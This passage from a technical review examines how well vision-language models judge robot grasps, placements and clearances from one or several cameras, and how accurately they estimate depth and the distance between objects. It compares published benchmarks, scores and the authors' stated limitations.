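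All of these recordings were successful demonstrations. The labels assume that progress rises steadily with time, so a model could score well by counting frames. To prevent this, Tu and colleagues also played clips backwards, froze them partway or jumped back several frames before continuing. AnyviewMeter tracked progress in these altered clips more closely than the other models did. On reversed clips, its rank agreement was 0.90–0.93, compared with 0.85–0.89 for the trained Robometer and 0.32–0.53 for the untrained version.

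A reversed demonstration still differs from a real failure. When a successful placement runs backwards, the gripper lifts the cup off the plate, but in a real failure the cup might slip, tip over or land on the rim. The test sets were also small, with eight demonstrations each for two of the tasks and 30 for the third.

The wrist camera's rays may have given AnyviewMeter an additional advantage. The arm's recorded position determines where the wrist camera is, so the rays also show where the gripper is. In a demonstration, the gripper's position is a good clue to progress, because the gripper goes down to the cup, up again and across to the plate. AnyviewMeter could have used this clue, which the comparison models didn't have, without interpreting the images any better. If the cup slipped out halfway, the gripper might still follow the same path, and relying on the clue would make a false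 acceptance more likely. Tu and colleagues didn't test the real tasks without rays, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The rays also require calibration, which means measuring each camera's lens, position and direction. A one-degree error in direction would displace a ray by 17 mm at one metre. That is small compared with a 14 cm token, so the model might tolerate it, but Tu and colleagues haven't tested this with real calibration errors. They also haven't used AnyviewMeter's scores to train a robot.

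### Robo-Dopamine with one view and with several

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) test verdicts on failures more directly in *Robo-Dopamine*. They trained a general judge on about 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulations and people's hands. The judge receives pictures of the start and the goal, along with a "before" and an "after" picture from each of three cameras, one in front and one on each wrist of a two-armed robot. All the pictures go into one query (joint input), and the judge estimates how much closer to the goal the "after" pictures are than the "before" pictures.

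The estimate for a gain is relative to the distance still to go. If progress rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the robot has covered half of what remained, so the correct answer is +50%. A loss is relative to the progress already made, so the correct answer for a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 is −50%. Applying the estimates one after another keeps total progress between 0 and 1.

For the completion test, Tan and colleagues recorded 60 real attempts at each of three tasks: stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. In each task, 20 attempts succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 20 failed, and the judge had to sort them into these three groups. It got 167 of the 180 right (92.8%) with several views and 151 (83.9%) with one view, the latter matching GPT-5's score.

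Both figures depend on the rule that converts progress scores into verdicts. An attempt counts as a success if the final score is above 0.8 and the average over the last third is above 0.6. Otherwise, it counts as a partial success if the average over the whole attempt is at least 0.4, and as a failure if not. The 92.8% is therefore the accuracy across three possible verdicts, not just success or failure. Some of the errors may be partial successes judged as failures, or the reverse, which would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the task is done.

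Tan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to hidden objects, such as a block covered by the robot's hand. They give the same explanation for why two rival single-view judges scored below 40%. This can't be the main reason, because Tan and colleagues' own judge reached 83.9% with one view. The rule for converting scores into verdicts may also have suited the rivals' scores badly.

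### Was the single-view version at a disadvantage?

The gap of nine percentage points may overstate the value of extra cameras, because the single-view version may have received unsuitable input. The judge's standard prompt has fixed places for pictures from the front camera and both wrist cameras, and it instructs the model to inspect the fingers in the wrist pictures. Tan and colleagues don't explain what they put in the wrist cameras' places in the single-view test. If they repeated the front picture, as in RRM-Bench-1K, the instructions didn't match the images.

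Their other results suggest that the one-view and several-view versions are the same model with different inputs. They measured how well shuffled frames could be put back in order using the model's scores, on seven collections of video. The larger model averaged 0.94–0.96 with several views, depending on how closely spaced the frames were, and 0.89–0.92 with one view. On EgoDex, a collection of first-person videos of human hands, the two versions had identical scores at every spacing, and so did the two versions of a smaller model. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to match that closely. The simplest explanation is that EgoDex has only one view, so both versions received the same input.

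A model trained mainly to use three cameras may do worse with one than a model built for a single camera. But Tan and colleagues randomly removed camera views during training, and the model tied with GPT-5, which both suggest that the disadvantage wasn't severe. The nine points are best read as what this model loses when it has fewer cameras. Measuring how much the additional views are worth would require training a single-camera judge with its own prompt and testing it on the same 180 attempts.

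### Agreement inside a single judge

Robo-Dopamine also has an optional safeguard that treats agreement as a sign of reliability. The judge estimates progress once by comparing the current pictures with the start, which gives F, and once by comparing them with the goal, which gives B. Tan and colleagues found that the two estimates tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations. They therefore weight each update to the score by

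w = exp(−α[(B − F)/M]²),

where M is the mean of the two estimates and α sets how strictly the check treats disagreement. With α = 20, the value in their simulated experiments, estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of about 0.76. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight close to zero, so the score barely changes.

This check can catch a model confused by an unfamiliar scene, but it is much less suited to cases where evidence is hidden, because both estimates use the same current pictures. If the gripper hides the gap under a block in all of them, F and B can both be 0.95, and the weight will be 1. "Multi-perspective" fusion, the paper's name for combining such estimates, refers to these different points of comparison, not to different cameras.

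### Can general-purpose models relate two views?

AnyviewMeter and Robo-Dopamine were both specially trained with several cameras. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well general-purpose models handle multiple views. Its benchmark, MV-RoboBench, has 1,708 multiple-choice questions about real robot scenes filmed by several cameras. Each question has five options, so random guessing scores about 20%. The questions test skills that a judge would need to combine views, though the models don't have to judge a finished attempt.

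The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the two best models in the test and from people.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is the same in another view? | 29.0 | 39.5 | 95.0 |
| How do the viewpoints relate? | 44.1 | 38.3 | 92.2 |
| Which objects are nearer or farther apart? | 55.2 | 56.2 | 94.0 |
| Are the objects' relative positions consistent in 3D? | 82.4 | 49.0 | 93.7 |
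| Is the next movement correct? | 68.4 | 50.9 | 89.7 |
| Which sequence of steps completes the task? | 79.4 | 65.2 | 86.3 |
| Which path is feasible? | 54.5 | 65.5 | 87.6 |
| Which way of handling the object is feasible? | 39.2 | 31.6 | 89.1 |
| All questions | 56.4 | 49.5 | 91.0 |

The first row is the most worrying for a multi-camera judge. The judge can tell that a cube is hovering from the mismatch between its positions in two pictures, but only if it first recognises that both show the same cube. GPT-5 did this kind of matching only slightly better than chance. Matching may be easy when there is one red cube on the table, but it is harder in a cluttered scene with several similar cups.

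The high scores for planning, by contrast, are weak evidence that a model combined the views. GPT-4-turbo chose the right sequence of steps 41.7% of the time from the text of the questions alone, while GPT-4o, which also received the pictures, did so 33.3% of the time. Models can apparently answer some of the planning questions from general knowledge of how such tasks go.

On the questions about 3D consistency, several models scored far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, including GPT-4.1 at 6.4%. Feng and colleagues interpret these scores as guessing, but scores this low suggest a systematic mistake, such as assuming that left and right are the same in both pictures.

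GPT-5's accuracy on the distance questions dropped by about 19% when it had only one of the two views. So it could make some use of additional pictures, even though it often failed to match objects between them.

Feng and colleagues also tried to help three weaker models with extra input. Adding views that software generated from the existing pictures made all three slightly worse, with GPT-4.1, for example, dropping from 29.9% to 28.0%. This is unsurprising, because software can only guess at what the original cameras didn't show. Adding estimated depth maps raised GPT-4.1's score to 33.1% but changed the other two models' scores by less than half a point. Skill with single pictures didn't reliably carry over to multiple views, since many models that did well on OmniSpatial, a single-view test of spatial reasoning, stayed close to chance on MV-RoboBench.

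These scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. GPT-6.1 Sol improved on RRM-Bench-1K when given views from three cameras, which shows that at least one newer model can use them together to judge robot attempts. That test doesn't measure whether the model matches objects correctly between views.

### Models built for robots

Google DeepMind gives general-purpose models additional training for robotics, and one intended use is judging success from several cameras. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe a model that relates several video streams to one another, even when objects are partly hidden. In their example, the model uses several views to detect when a robot has put a blue pen into a black pen holder. They tested single-view and multi-view success detection on different examples and warn that the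 results are not comparable, so the tests can't show how much the extra cameras help.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), which announces its successor, puts more emphasis on time. The new model judges success from raw video instead of still images, so it can catch spills and slips in the middle of an attempt. It assigned frames to the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Neither result isolates the effect of a second camera, and an error of nearly a second could matter if the decisive view is clear only briefly.

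The accompanying model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A laboratory could still use the model to sort recordings or decide whether to retry a placement. Before relying on it with several cameras, the laboratory could show the model the same attempts from each camera alone and from all of them together, and check its judgments against the known outcomes. The published figures don't include this comparison.

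## How well vision-language models estimate depth and distance

Recognising a hovering cube from two views takes some sense of where things are in space, and so does judging a gap from a single view. Benchmarks often merge several abilities of this kind into one score for "spatial reasoning". Suppose a red and a green cube stand on a table:

- *Depth ordering* means telling which cube is nearer the camera.
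- *Metric depth* means stating how far a point on one cube is from the camera, in physical units.
- *Object distance* means stating how far apart the two cubes are.
- *Layout consistency* means giving the cubes the same relative positions when a different camera shows them.

A model can have one of these abilities and lack the others. If it doubles every depth, it still puts the cubes in the right order and gives the same layout from every camera, but all its distances are twice the true values. If it answers "20 cm" to every question about object distance, its answers are perfectly consistent but don't depend on the images.

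Three earlier projects shaped how researchers test depth and distance estimation. SpatialVLM (2024) trained a model on distance questions that software generated from pictures. BLINK (2024) included questions about which of two marked points is nearer the camera, among many other visual tasks. VSI-Bench (2025) asked for sizes and distances in videos of rooms. The models first tested in these projects are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

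### Which things are nearer

Recent evaluations rarely report depth ordering on its own, so the evidence for current models is indirect. *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon alongside dedicated depth models on single pictures of indoor, outdoor and aerial scenes. Before scoring, it adjusted a model's depths for each picture with one scale factor and one offset, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the true depths. A model that places everything twice as far away is therefore not penalized. The remaining error shows how well the model captured the relative spacing of near and far things.

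After this correction, the average relative error was 23% for Argon, 27% for Opus and 29% for Astra. It was 11% for VGGT-Ω, a model built to reconstruct 3D scenes from images. The three general-purpose models put 66–74% of points within 25% of the true depth, but only 16–20% within 3%. In one picture of a library corridor, Opus and Astra gave nearly the same depth for every point, so their estimates didn't show which points were closer to the camera.

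A model that makes these errors can still get the order of depths right, because errors at neighbouring points tend to be in the same direction. But if one cube is a metre from the camera and another is 50 mm behind it, their depths differ by only 5%, far less than the typical error. GPT-5 also fell far short of people on MV-RoboBench's questions about which objects were nearer or farther apart.

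Vision-language models are improving quickly at this task. The lowest average error in *SpatialArena* fell from 33% for a 2025 model to 23% for Argon. At that rate, these models would match the best current depth specialist in the second half of 2028, though two models are too few for a reliable forecast.

### Metric depth and the two-metre guess

Correcting each picture's scale hides whether a model can estimate absolute distances. Yu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine image datasets in *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs*. They marked a point with an arrow, asked for its distance from the camera and counted answers within 25% of the truth as correct. For comparison, they scored a program that always answers 2.0 m, which is correct whenever the point is between about 1.6 and 2.5 m away.

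The table shows the percentage of correct answers on all nine collections and the average for the four that contain only indoor scenes.

| Model | All | Indoor |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2.0 m | 16 | 32 |
| SpaceLLaVA-13B | 5 | 9 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 6 | 8 |
| SpatialRGPT-8B | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 49 |
| DepthLM-12B | 73 | 79 |
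| DepthVLM-4B | 87 | 89 |

SpaceLLaVA, Cambrian-S and SpatialRGPT all had special training in spatial questions, but they still did worse than the constant answer, both on average and on every indoor collection. Outdoors, where hardly anything is two metres away, Cambrian-S and SpatialRGPT did slightly better than the constant answer.

The format of the question may explain part of this. SpatialRGPT normally receives a mask that marks the region in question, so it may not have interpreted the arrow correctly. These are also fairly small models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.5, the newest general-purpose model in the comparison, clearly beat the constant, but it was still wrong about half of the indoor points despite the generous tolerance.

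Three examples in *DepthEvidence* (2026) show that a single correction factor wouldn't necessarily fix such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a classroom sign at 2.11 m when it was 1.25 m away, and the far end of a car at 41 m instead of 27 m. But it placed a pole at 10 m instead of 16 m. The paper uses these examples to show the advantages of its own model, so they don't indicate how often Gemini makes errors of this size.

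### Distances between objects

A pinhole camera's image gives an object's direction, so a depth estimate for each of two objects is enough to locate them and calculate the distance between them. For example, one cube might be 1.00 m from the camera and another 1.05 m away, directly behind the first. If the model overestimates both depths by 2%, it overestimates the 50 mm difference by 1 mm. If it instead makes independent errors of about 20 mm in each depth, the typical error in the difference is √2 × 20, or 28 mm. Estimating the distance between objects can therefore be much harder than estimating metric depth, depending on how much the two depth errors cancel.

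*Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two abilities on 1,340 questions about pictures of indoor scenes. Each question gives a few measurements, such as the length of a table, and the model must estimate another. The score, mean relative accuracy, is the percentage of ten error tolerances, ranging from 50% down to 5%, that an answer meets. An answer that is 12% off meets eight of the ten and scores 80.

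| | Depth | Object distance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9 | 21.1 |
| MetricReasoner | 65.7 | 19.8 |

Fourteen of the 15 existing models did better on depth than on object distance. The exception was the smallest, which did badly on both. All 15 date from 2025 or earlier, and the two commercial models are the cheaper versions in their families.

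Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Xi and colleagues measure object distance between the closest points of two objects, so the true value can be small. An error of 5 cm is 50% of a 10 cm distance but only 2.5% of a 2 m depth. However, they scored people in the same way, and people did slightly better on object distance than on depth, so the pictures and measurements contained enough information for much better answers than the models gave.

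Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with rewards for accurate measurements. The resulting model, MetricReasoner, scored about 21 points higher on depth but about one point lower on object distance. A developer who saw only the depth results might wrongly conclude that the model had also become better at measuring gaps.

Dedicated geometry models show a similar split. In *Pumpire*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) stuck two markers in each of 100 real scenes and measured the distance between them with a tape. Good scores for both depth and camera parameters did not guarantee accurate distances. On the 76 easier scenes, the best single-image model, Metric3D v2, had an average error of 10.6%. MoGe-3 had an average error of 29.2%, although it came second in the single-image test in *SpatialArena*. The two tests use different images, but the contrast is plausible because *SpatialArena* removes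 errors of scale, which *Pumpire* counts.

### Steady answers across views

When several cameras film the same two objects, the true distance between them is the same in every view. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) tested whether a model's steady answers across views show that it has understood the scene. The test used 176 pairs of image regions from computer-generated rooms, real rooms and street scenes. Each pair was visible in two to ten views, which yielded 1,308 questions in total. The wording stayed the same for every view, and the models ran without random variation, so only the picture could change the answer.

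A steady answer is correct behaviour if the answer is right. Bhat and Yamasaki therefore combine the average error with two measures of how far a model's answers collapse onto a few values. One is the share of all answers taken up by the commonest value. The other is the *effective support*, which is

1 / Σp(y)²,

where p(y) is the share of answers with the value y. A model that answers "1 m" half the time and "2 m" the other half has an effective support of 2. With ten equally common answers, it would be 10.

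The geometry-only baseline was ZoeDepth, a 2023 depth model with no language component. Bhat and Yamasaki took the median depth it predicted for each region, used it to place the region's centre in 3D space, and calculated the distance between the centres.

| Model | Average error | Commonest answer | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1.0% | 449.8 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 3.9% | 147.3 |
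| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% | 12.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 29.7% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7.79 m | 55.5% | 3.2 |

Qwen2-VL gave the same distance in two out of five answers, although the scenes ranged from rooms to streets, so its answers can't have depended much on the differences between scenes. If a model's estimates agree across cameras for this reason, a multi-camera judge should not count the agreement as confirmation.

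The comparison with ZoeDepth needs more care, for three reasons. Language models tend to answer in round numbers, which reduces the variety of their answers even when they use the image. A higher effective support also doesn't necessarily mean better estimates. If each of the 176 pairs has one true distance, a perfect model would give at most 176 different answers, so ZoeDepth's value of 450 means its answers changed between views of the same pair. Finally, calculating positions from depth requires the camera's focal length, which the other models' prompts didn't include.

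ZoeDepth's lower error also appears to come entirely from the street scenes, where its average error was 8.10 m and Qwen2-VL's was 16.57 m. Weighting the published averages by the number of questions gives indoor errors of about 3.6 m for ZoeDepth and 3.5 m for Qwen2-VL. The study is therefore good evidence that small vision-language models give stereotyped answers, but not that a geometry model measures indoor distances better.

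Bhat and Yamasaki also examined three models' internal representations, using 512 pairs of views for which a model had given the same answer to within 0.1 m. They compared the lists of numbers that represented the two inputs inside the model. In SpatialRGPT, the lists were almost identical, so the change of view had barely affected them. In Qwen2-VL and DepthLM, the lists differed in every pair, even though the answers were the same. Giving the same answer is not a problem when it is correct, because two pictures of the same scene should lead to the same distance. The differences may also reflect colours or backgrounds rather than geometry, so they don't show that Qwen2-VL encoded the relevant evidence but failed to use it.

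All the models in this study date from 2023 to 2025. *SpatialArena* has newer results on consistency between video frames, but only for open vision-language models. It allows one correction of scale and offset for the whole video, so a model scores worse if its scale drifts. The best of these models, SenseNova-Vision, had an average error of 27%, compared with 6.5% for VGGT-Ω. The test did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini. In MV-RoboBench, GPT-5 did well on questions about 3D consistency but could rarely match an object between two views.

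### Why the numbers are wrong

One of several proposed causes of these errors is that the model doesn't know the camera's focal length. A 50 mm cube that appears 28 pixels wide could be one metre from one camera or two metres from another with twice the focal length. Yu and colleagues tested the effect on training by resizing every picture as if it came from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Compared with training on the original pictures, this raised accuracy from 63% to 91% on one indoor collection and from 80% to 88% on one of street scenes. The experiment shows that mixed focal lengths in training reduce accuracy, but not whether GPT-5.5 would estimate distances better if the prompt stated the focal length.

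An object of known size could also supply the missing scale. If an object of width W at distance Z appears w pixels wide, the focal length is wZ/W, and a model can use it to measure other objects. But the number of reference measurements made little difference to MetricReasoner, which scored 47.6 with none, 48.6 with four and 46.9 with five. Xi and colleagues read the written reasoning of open models and found that the models usually compared sizes in pixels and neglected perspective. This works if the target and the reference are the same distance from the camera, but if the target is twice as far away, the model will estimate it at half its real size. Gemini 2.5 Flash could work out the focal length first, as the geometry requires, but its overall score was only 34.

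Another proposed cause is a lack of training data, because people who caption pictures rarely say how far away things are. No study here compares otherwise identical models trained with and without captions that state distances. DepthLM provides indirect support. It answers in words like any other language model and reached 73% after training on depth questions, so writing distances as text is evidently not the obstacle. However, Yu and colleagues report that after this training DepthLM responds to every question with a depth, which would make it useless for judging whether a cup is on a plate.

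A third possibility is that the model loses fine positional detail when it converts a picture into visual tokens. DepthVLM, which Yu and colleagues built from Qwen3-VL, offers a way to test this. They added a *depth head*, a small network that estimates a depth for every pixel. The head takes information from three intermediate layers of the vision encoder and the last layer of the language model, enlarges it to a finer grid, and combines it into one depth map. It has 34 million parameters, less than 1% as many as the language model.

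Training compares the logarithms of the predicted and true depths. If dᵢ is the difference between them at pixel i, the penalty is

√[mean(dᵢ²) − 0.5 × (mean(dᵢ))²].

If every predicted depth is too large by the same factor, all the differences equal c, and the penalty is about 0.71c. If the differences are just as large but half are positive and half negative, the penalty is c. The head therefore learns absolute scale, but errors in the shape of the scene carry a larger penalty.

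In the first stage of training, Yu and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL and trained only the head. On four datasets, this head was right for 74–78% of points, while the same 4B model was right for 1–22% when it answered in words. A head that used only the frozen language model's layers still reached 71–76%. The visual tokens must therefore contain much information about depth that the model fails to put into words, which suggests that it misreads the evidence rather than lacking it. However, the head learned from millions of points with known depths and from images with a standard focal length, so the comparison overstates how much the model had learned about depth before this training.

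Some detail is lost, since adding the vision encoder's intermediate layers to the language model's layers raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points in the fully trained version. The test's 25% tolerance is too coarse to show whether the tokens preserve a difference of a few millimetres.

DepthVLM's accuracy is also less certain than the 87% in the table suggests. In *SpatialArena*, its estimates were within 25% of the true depth for only 55% of points, even after the correction for scale and offset. That test includes more unusual views. It also supplied no camera parameters, so DepthVLM may have lacked its usual adjustment for focal length.

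Bhat and Yamasaki suggest that models learn typical distances and use them when the picture is ambiguous. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it. A direct test could move two objects apart and change nothing else, or swap a real apple for a toy half its size, and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Do room-scale results apply to a tabletop?

Someone who builds models to judge robot manipulation could object that most of these tests involve rooms and streets. On a table, everything is within about a metre of the camera, and the judge rarely has to give a distance. For example, it can often use the exposed face of the lower cube to tell that another cube isn't stacked on it, without measuring anything.

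Room-scale scores don't carry over to tabletop scenes. If every object on the table is between 60 and 90 cm from the camera, a model that always answers "75 cm" is within 25% every time. It would score 100% on the measure that Yu and colleagues use without using any information from the scene. How distance is defined also matters more at this scale. In an example from *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026), which equips a model with measuring tools, a television and a picture are 3.20 m apart at their closest points and 3.34 m apart at their centres. For two 50 mm cubes with a 10 mm gap, the distance between centres is six times the gap.

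Direct tests on tabletops are not encouraging. In *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026) photographed 151 arrangements of blocks, bottles, tools and other small objects. They gave each model one colour picture and a list of possible labels, and asked it to name the objects, locate them in the picture and estimate their distance from the camera. Printed markers in a second photograph, which the models didn't see, supplied the true positions.

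GPT-5.4 named 96% of the objects and located them with a median error of 17 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide, but its median depth error was 152 mm. The median depth error was 97 mm for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 192 and 414 mm for two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Newer models may do better, but the smallest of these errors is about as large as the 100 mm between the stacked cube and the one behind the stack in the earlier example. It may also be little better than the error from giving the same answer every time. If the objects were spread evenly over 40 cm of depth, always answering the middle of that range would give a median error of 100 mm.

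Dedicated depth models also have trouble with scale in robot laboratories. *FlowBench* (2026) describes using Depth Anything 3 on four collections of robot recordings, where the model's distances were 1.95, 1.15, 0.61 and 0.84 times what they should have been. The correction is approximate because it relied on objects of standard size, such as a 12 cm can. In the first collection, toy food made that check unreliable.

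Depth estimates may be worse from wrist cameras because these cameras often tilt. *SpatialArena* found that, in scenes filmed by several cameras, three leading depth models made errors more than twice as large with tilted cameras as with upright ones. The models had probably learned to rely on the ground being at the bottom of the picture. Across ten models, nearly all of them built specifically for geometry, errors were also larger for objects less than a metre away than for objects one to five metres away. But the pictures of near objects often included distant buildings, and the same scale correction had to fit both, so errors might be smaller in a picture showing only a table.

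A model can make a large error in depth without making a large error in the gap between two objects. If Sonnet places both the cup and the plate 97 mm too far away, their relative position is still right, but if it places only the cup too far away, the cup seems to be behind the plate. The median errors that Saccon and colleagues report for individual objects don't distinguish between these cases.

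## Misjudged grasps, placements and clearances

A judge usually has to decide whether the fingers closed around the cup, whether the cup is resting on the plate, or whether the arm missed the glass next to it, rather than state a distance in millimetres. Some of these decisions allow much more error than others. A 50 mm cube is inside a box 150 mm deep if its centre is within 50 mm of the middle. A grasp of the same cube might tolerate about half that error, and inserting a peg may allow only a millimetre or two. A cube 1 mm above the plate is not resting on it.

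Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a median depth error of 97 mm on tabletop scenes, which is larger than all of these tolerances. It may still reach the right verdict by using other cues, such as which object covers which.

### Closed around the object or in front of it

A two-fingered gripper holds an object by pressing on opposite sides hard enough for friction to carry its weight. Suppose a gripper opens to 80 mm, has fingers 20 mm wide and reaches down for a 50 mm cube. It has 15 mm to spare on each side before a finger lands on top of the cube. In the other horizontal direction, a finger touches the cube's side only if the finger's centre is within 35 mm of the cube's centre. In a front camera's view, the fingers close from left and right. If the gripper stops 40 mm too near the camera, they close on air in front of the cube but may still seem to be gripping it. The same illusion misled OpenAI's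 human evaluators in the experiments by Christiano and others (2017).

Some tasks have a much smaller margin for error. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* that a gripper misalignment of 1 mm can make an attempt fail. In the image from the example camera, one metre from the scene, 1 mm spans about half a pixel.

The spacing of the fingers often shows that a grasp has missed. The fingers meet if they close on nothing, but stay 50 mm apart, or about 28 pixels in the full-size image, if they are holding the cube. If both fingertips are visible and the judge still accepts a missed grasp, it has misread the image. The cue is weaker for thin objects. A drawer handle 8 mm thick keeps the fingers about four pixels apart, or less than two when the image is shrunk to 256 pixels wide. If one finger is behind the other, the spacing isn't visible, and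 the judge has to check whether the object later moves with the gripper.

Touching an object is also easier than holding it. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) includes a judging prompt for cluttered simulated scenes that separates the two. Under this prompt, contact with the target shows that the robot went for the right object, but a successful grasp also requires the gripper to close around it. An overhead camera may not show whether the gripper is holding a cup or only pushing it across the table.

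General-purpose models often miss failed grasps even when the evidence is there. Navasardyan and colleagues read through wrong verdicts in FailBench and found that judges mostly missed cases where the gripper closed on nothing or the object slipped out. They saw no sign that accuracy depended on the type of robot.

Lee and colleagues describe a clear case in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's robotics model, misjudged a grasp. The robot was supposed to pull out a drawer, but the gripper ended up to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. The model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had dragged the box. Even a judge unsure about the grasp could have rejected this attempt, because the drawer was closed at the end.

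The same model also scored a successful attempt too low. The robot opened the drawer, but the model gave the attempt 2 out of 5 and described the gripper as still in front of the handle at the end. The descriptions came from a separate request, so they may not show how the model arrived at its scores.

### Judges trained on failures

Training on failures can help a great deal. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to compare images from before and after each step of a task. Its simulated failures were made by altering successful runs, such as by leaving the gripper open or sending it slightly off target. In tests, the model correctly classified 91% of the successful steps and 76% of the failed ones. Its detection rate varied with the type of failure.

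| Type of failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| No progress | 96% |
| Gripper closes or pushes but misses | 89% |
| Gripper does not close | 86% |
| Wrong object | 85% |
| Wrong final state or placement | 61% |

The high rates for failed grasps seem to conflict with FailBench, but Guardian had trained on the same kinds of failure. Also, most of the failed grasps in its tests were probably simulated, since the simulated test set is more than three times as large as the two sets of real attempts combined. In one real attempt, Guardian judged that the robot had grasped a plate it had missed. The "no progress" cases were even easier, because Pacaud and colleagues made them by reusing the starting picture of a real recording as the final one.

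A judge may also recognise a failure without knowing that the grasp was at fault. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,202 real attempts by a two-armed robot and used 500 of them as a test. They asked models whether the robot had succeeded and, if not, which of four main types of failure had occurred. The types were a gripper in the wrong position or at the wrong angle, a gripper that didn't open or close properly, a faulty plan, and human interference.

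GPT-4o correctly judged whether an attempt succeeded or failed 93.4% of the time, but it named the right type of failure only 40.9% of the time. The 93.4% is weak evidence of skill because most attempts failed. The failure rate was 87% across the whole collection, and the published percentages imply that 445 of the 500 test attempts failed, so always answering "failed" would score 89%. GPT-4o misjudged success or failure in 33 test attempts. If all 33 were successes that it judged to be failures, it rejected 60% of the 55 successful attempts.

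A smaller model that Zeng and colleagues trained on their collection named the right type 90.8% of the time, so the videos must contain much of the evidence that GPT-4o failed to use. But at least 17 of the 22 test tasks also appear in the training data, and people operating the arms by remote control produced nearly all the failures. The trained model may have learned what failure looks like in those recordings, and might do worse on an unfamiliar policy's mistakes.

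### Resting, inside or fully inserted

An object rests on a surface when the surface carries its weight, so that nothing moves when the gripper lets go. If there is a gap between them, even one too small to see in the image, the object isn't resting on the surface.

Lee and colleagues also describe a robot that was supposed to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The video ends with the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5 and described a final step in which the gripper lowered the monkey onto the towel.

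Lee and colleagues describe the last frame in two ways, which makes it harder to tell whether the view or the model was at fault. In a caption they call the monkey "obviously hovering", which would mean that the model misread the picture. In the text they call the frame ambiguous, which would mean that the picture didn't settle the question and the model guessed. Full marks would be unjustified in either case.

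The verdict also depends on how strictly a developer defines a placement. In Lee and colleagues' scoring guide, still holding the object at the end can be a minor fault that lowers the score from 5 to 4, if the object is otherwise in the right place. A toy that touches the towel while still in the gripper might therefore earn a 4, even if it would topple over on release, and a developer who counts a 4 as a success would accept it.

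An object inside a box is below the rim and between all the walls. An object beside or behind the box can look as if it is inside. If the camera can see over the front wall, the judge can tell these cases apart without measuring anything. An object inside the box covers part of the back wall, while the back wall covers the lower part of an object behind it. A judge that confuses them in such a view has misread the image. If the front wall blocks the view, the final frame doesn't show enough to tell whether the object is inside.

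Insertion requires the peg to reach its full depth, and an ordinary fixed camera may not show the last few millimetres. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes peg insertion and plugging in a charger among its 16 tasks. But its main results group scores by task length and question type, so they don't show how often a judge mistakes a partly inserted plug for a fully inserted one.

Guardian's 61% for wrong states and placements is the closest available figure for placement errors in general, but it does not measure how well the model judges depth. For real recordings, Pacaud and colleagues changed the instruction but not the images, for example by replacing one preposition with another, so that a correct placement became a wrong one. If Guardian accepts that placement, it has failed to check the destination against the instruction, which can happen even when it sees both clearly.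 Judges in RRM-Bench-1K also accept wrong destinations when the placement is visible.

One of Guardian's errors involved a spatial relation. The model detected that the robot had moved a pot to the burner on the right, but not that the pot was above the burner instead of below it. The published example doesn't show whether the model misjudged a distance or overlooked the word "below".

### Near miss or contact

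A clearance rule concerns the smallest gap between two surfaces during a movement. It may only forbid contact, or it may require a margin, such as 20 mm between the arm and a glass. An arm that passes between the camera and the glass can look like a violation because the two overlap in the image, even when they are far apart.

A single camera can rule out contact more easily than confirm it. If a robot arm is touching a glass, the point of contact lies on both objects, so their outlines must meet or overlap in the image. If both outlines are fully visible with background between them, the arm and the glass are not touching at that moment.

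The width of the strip also sets a lower limit on the gap. In the middle of the example camera's image, a width of 20 mm covers about 11 pixels at a distance of one metre. If the arm and the glass are both at least a metre away and their outlines are at least 11 pixels apart, the gap must be at least 20 mm. Any difference in their distances from the camera can only make it larger. For this verdict, the judge needs only a rough estimate of the objects' distance, not an accurate depth for each.

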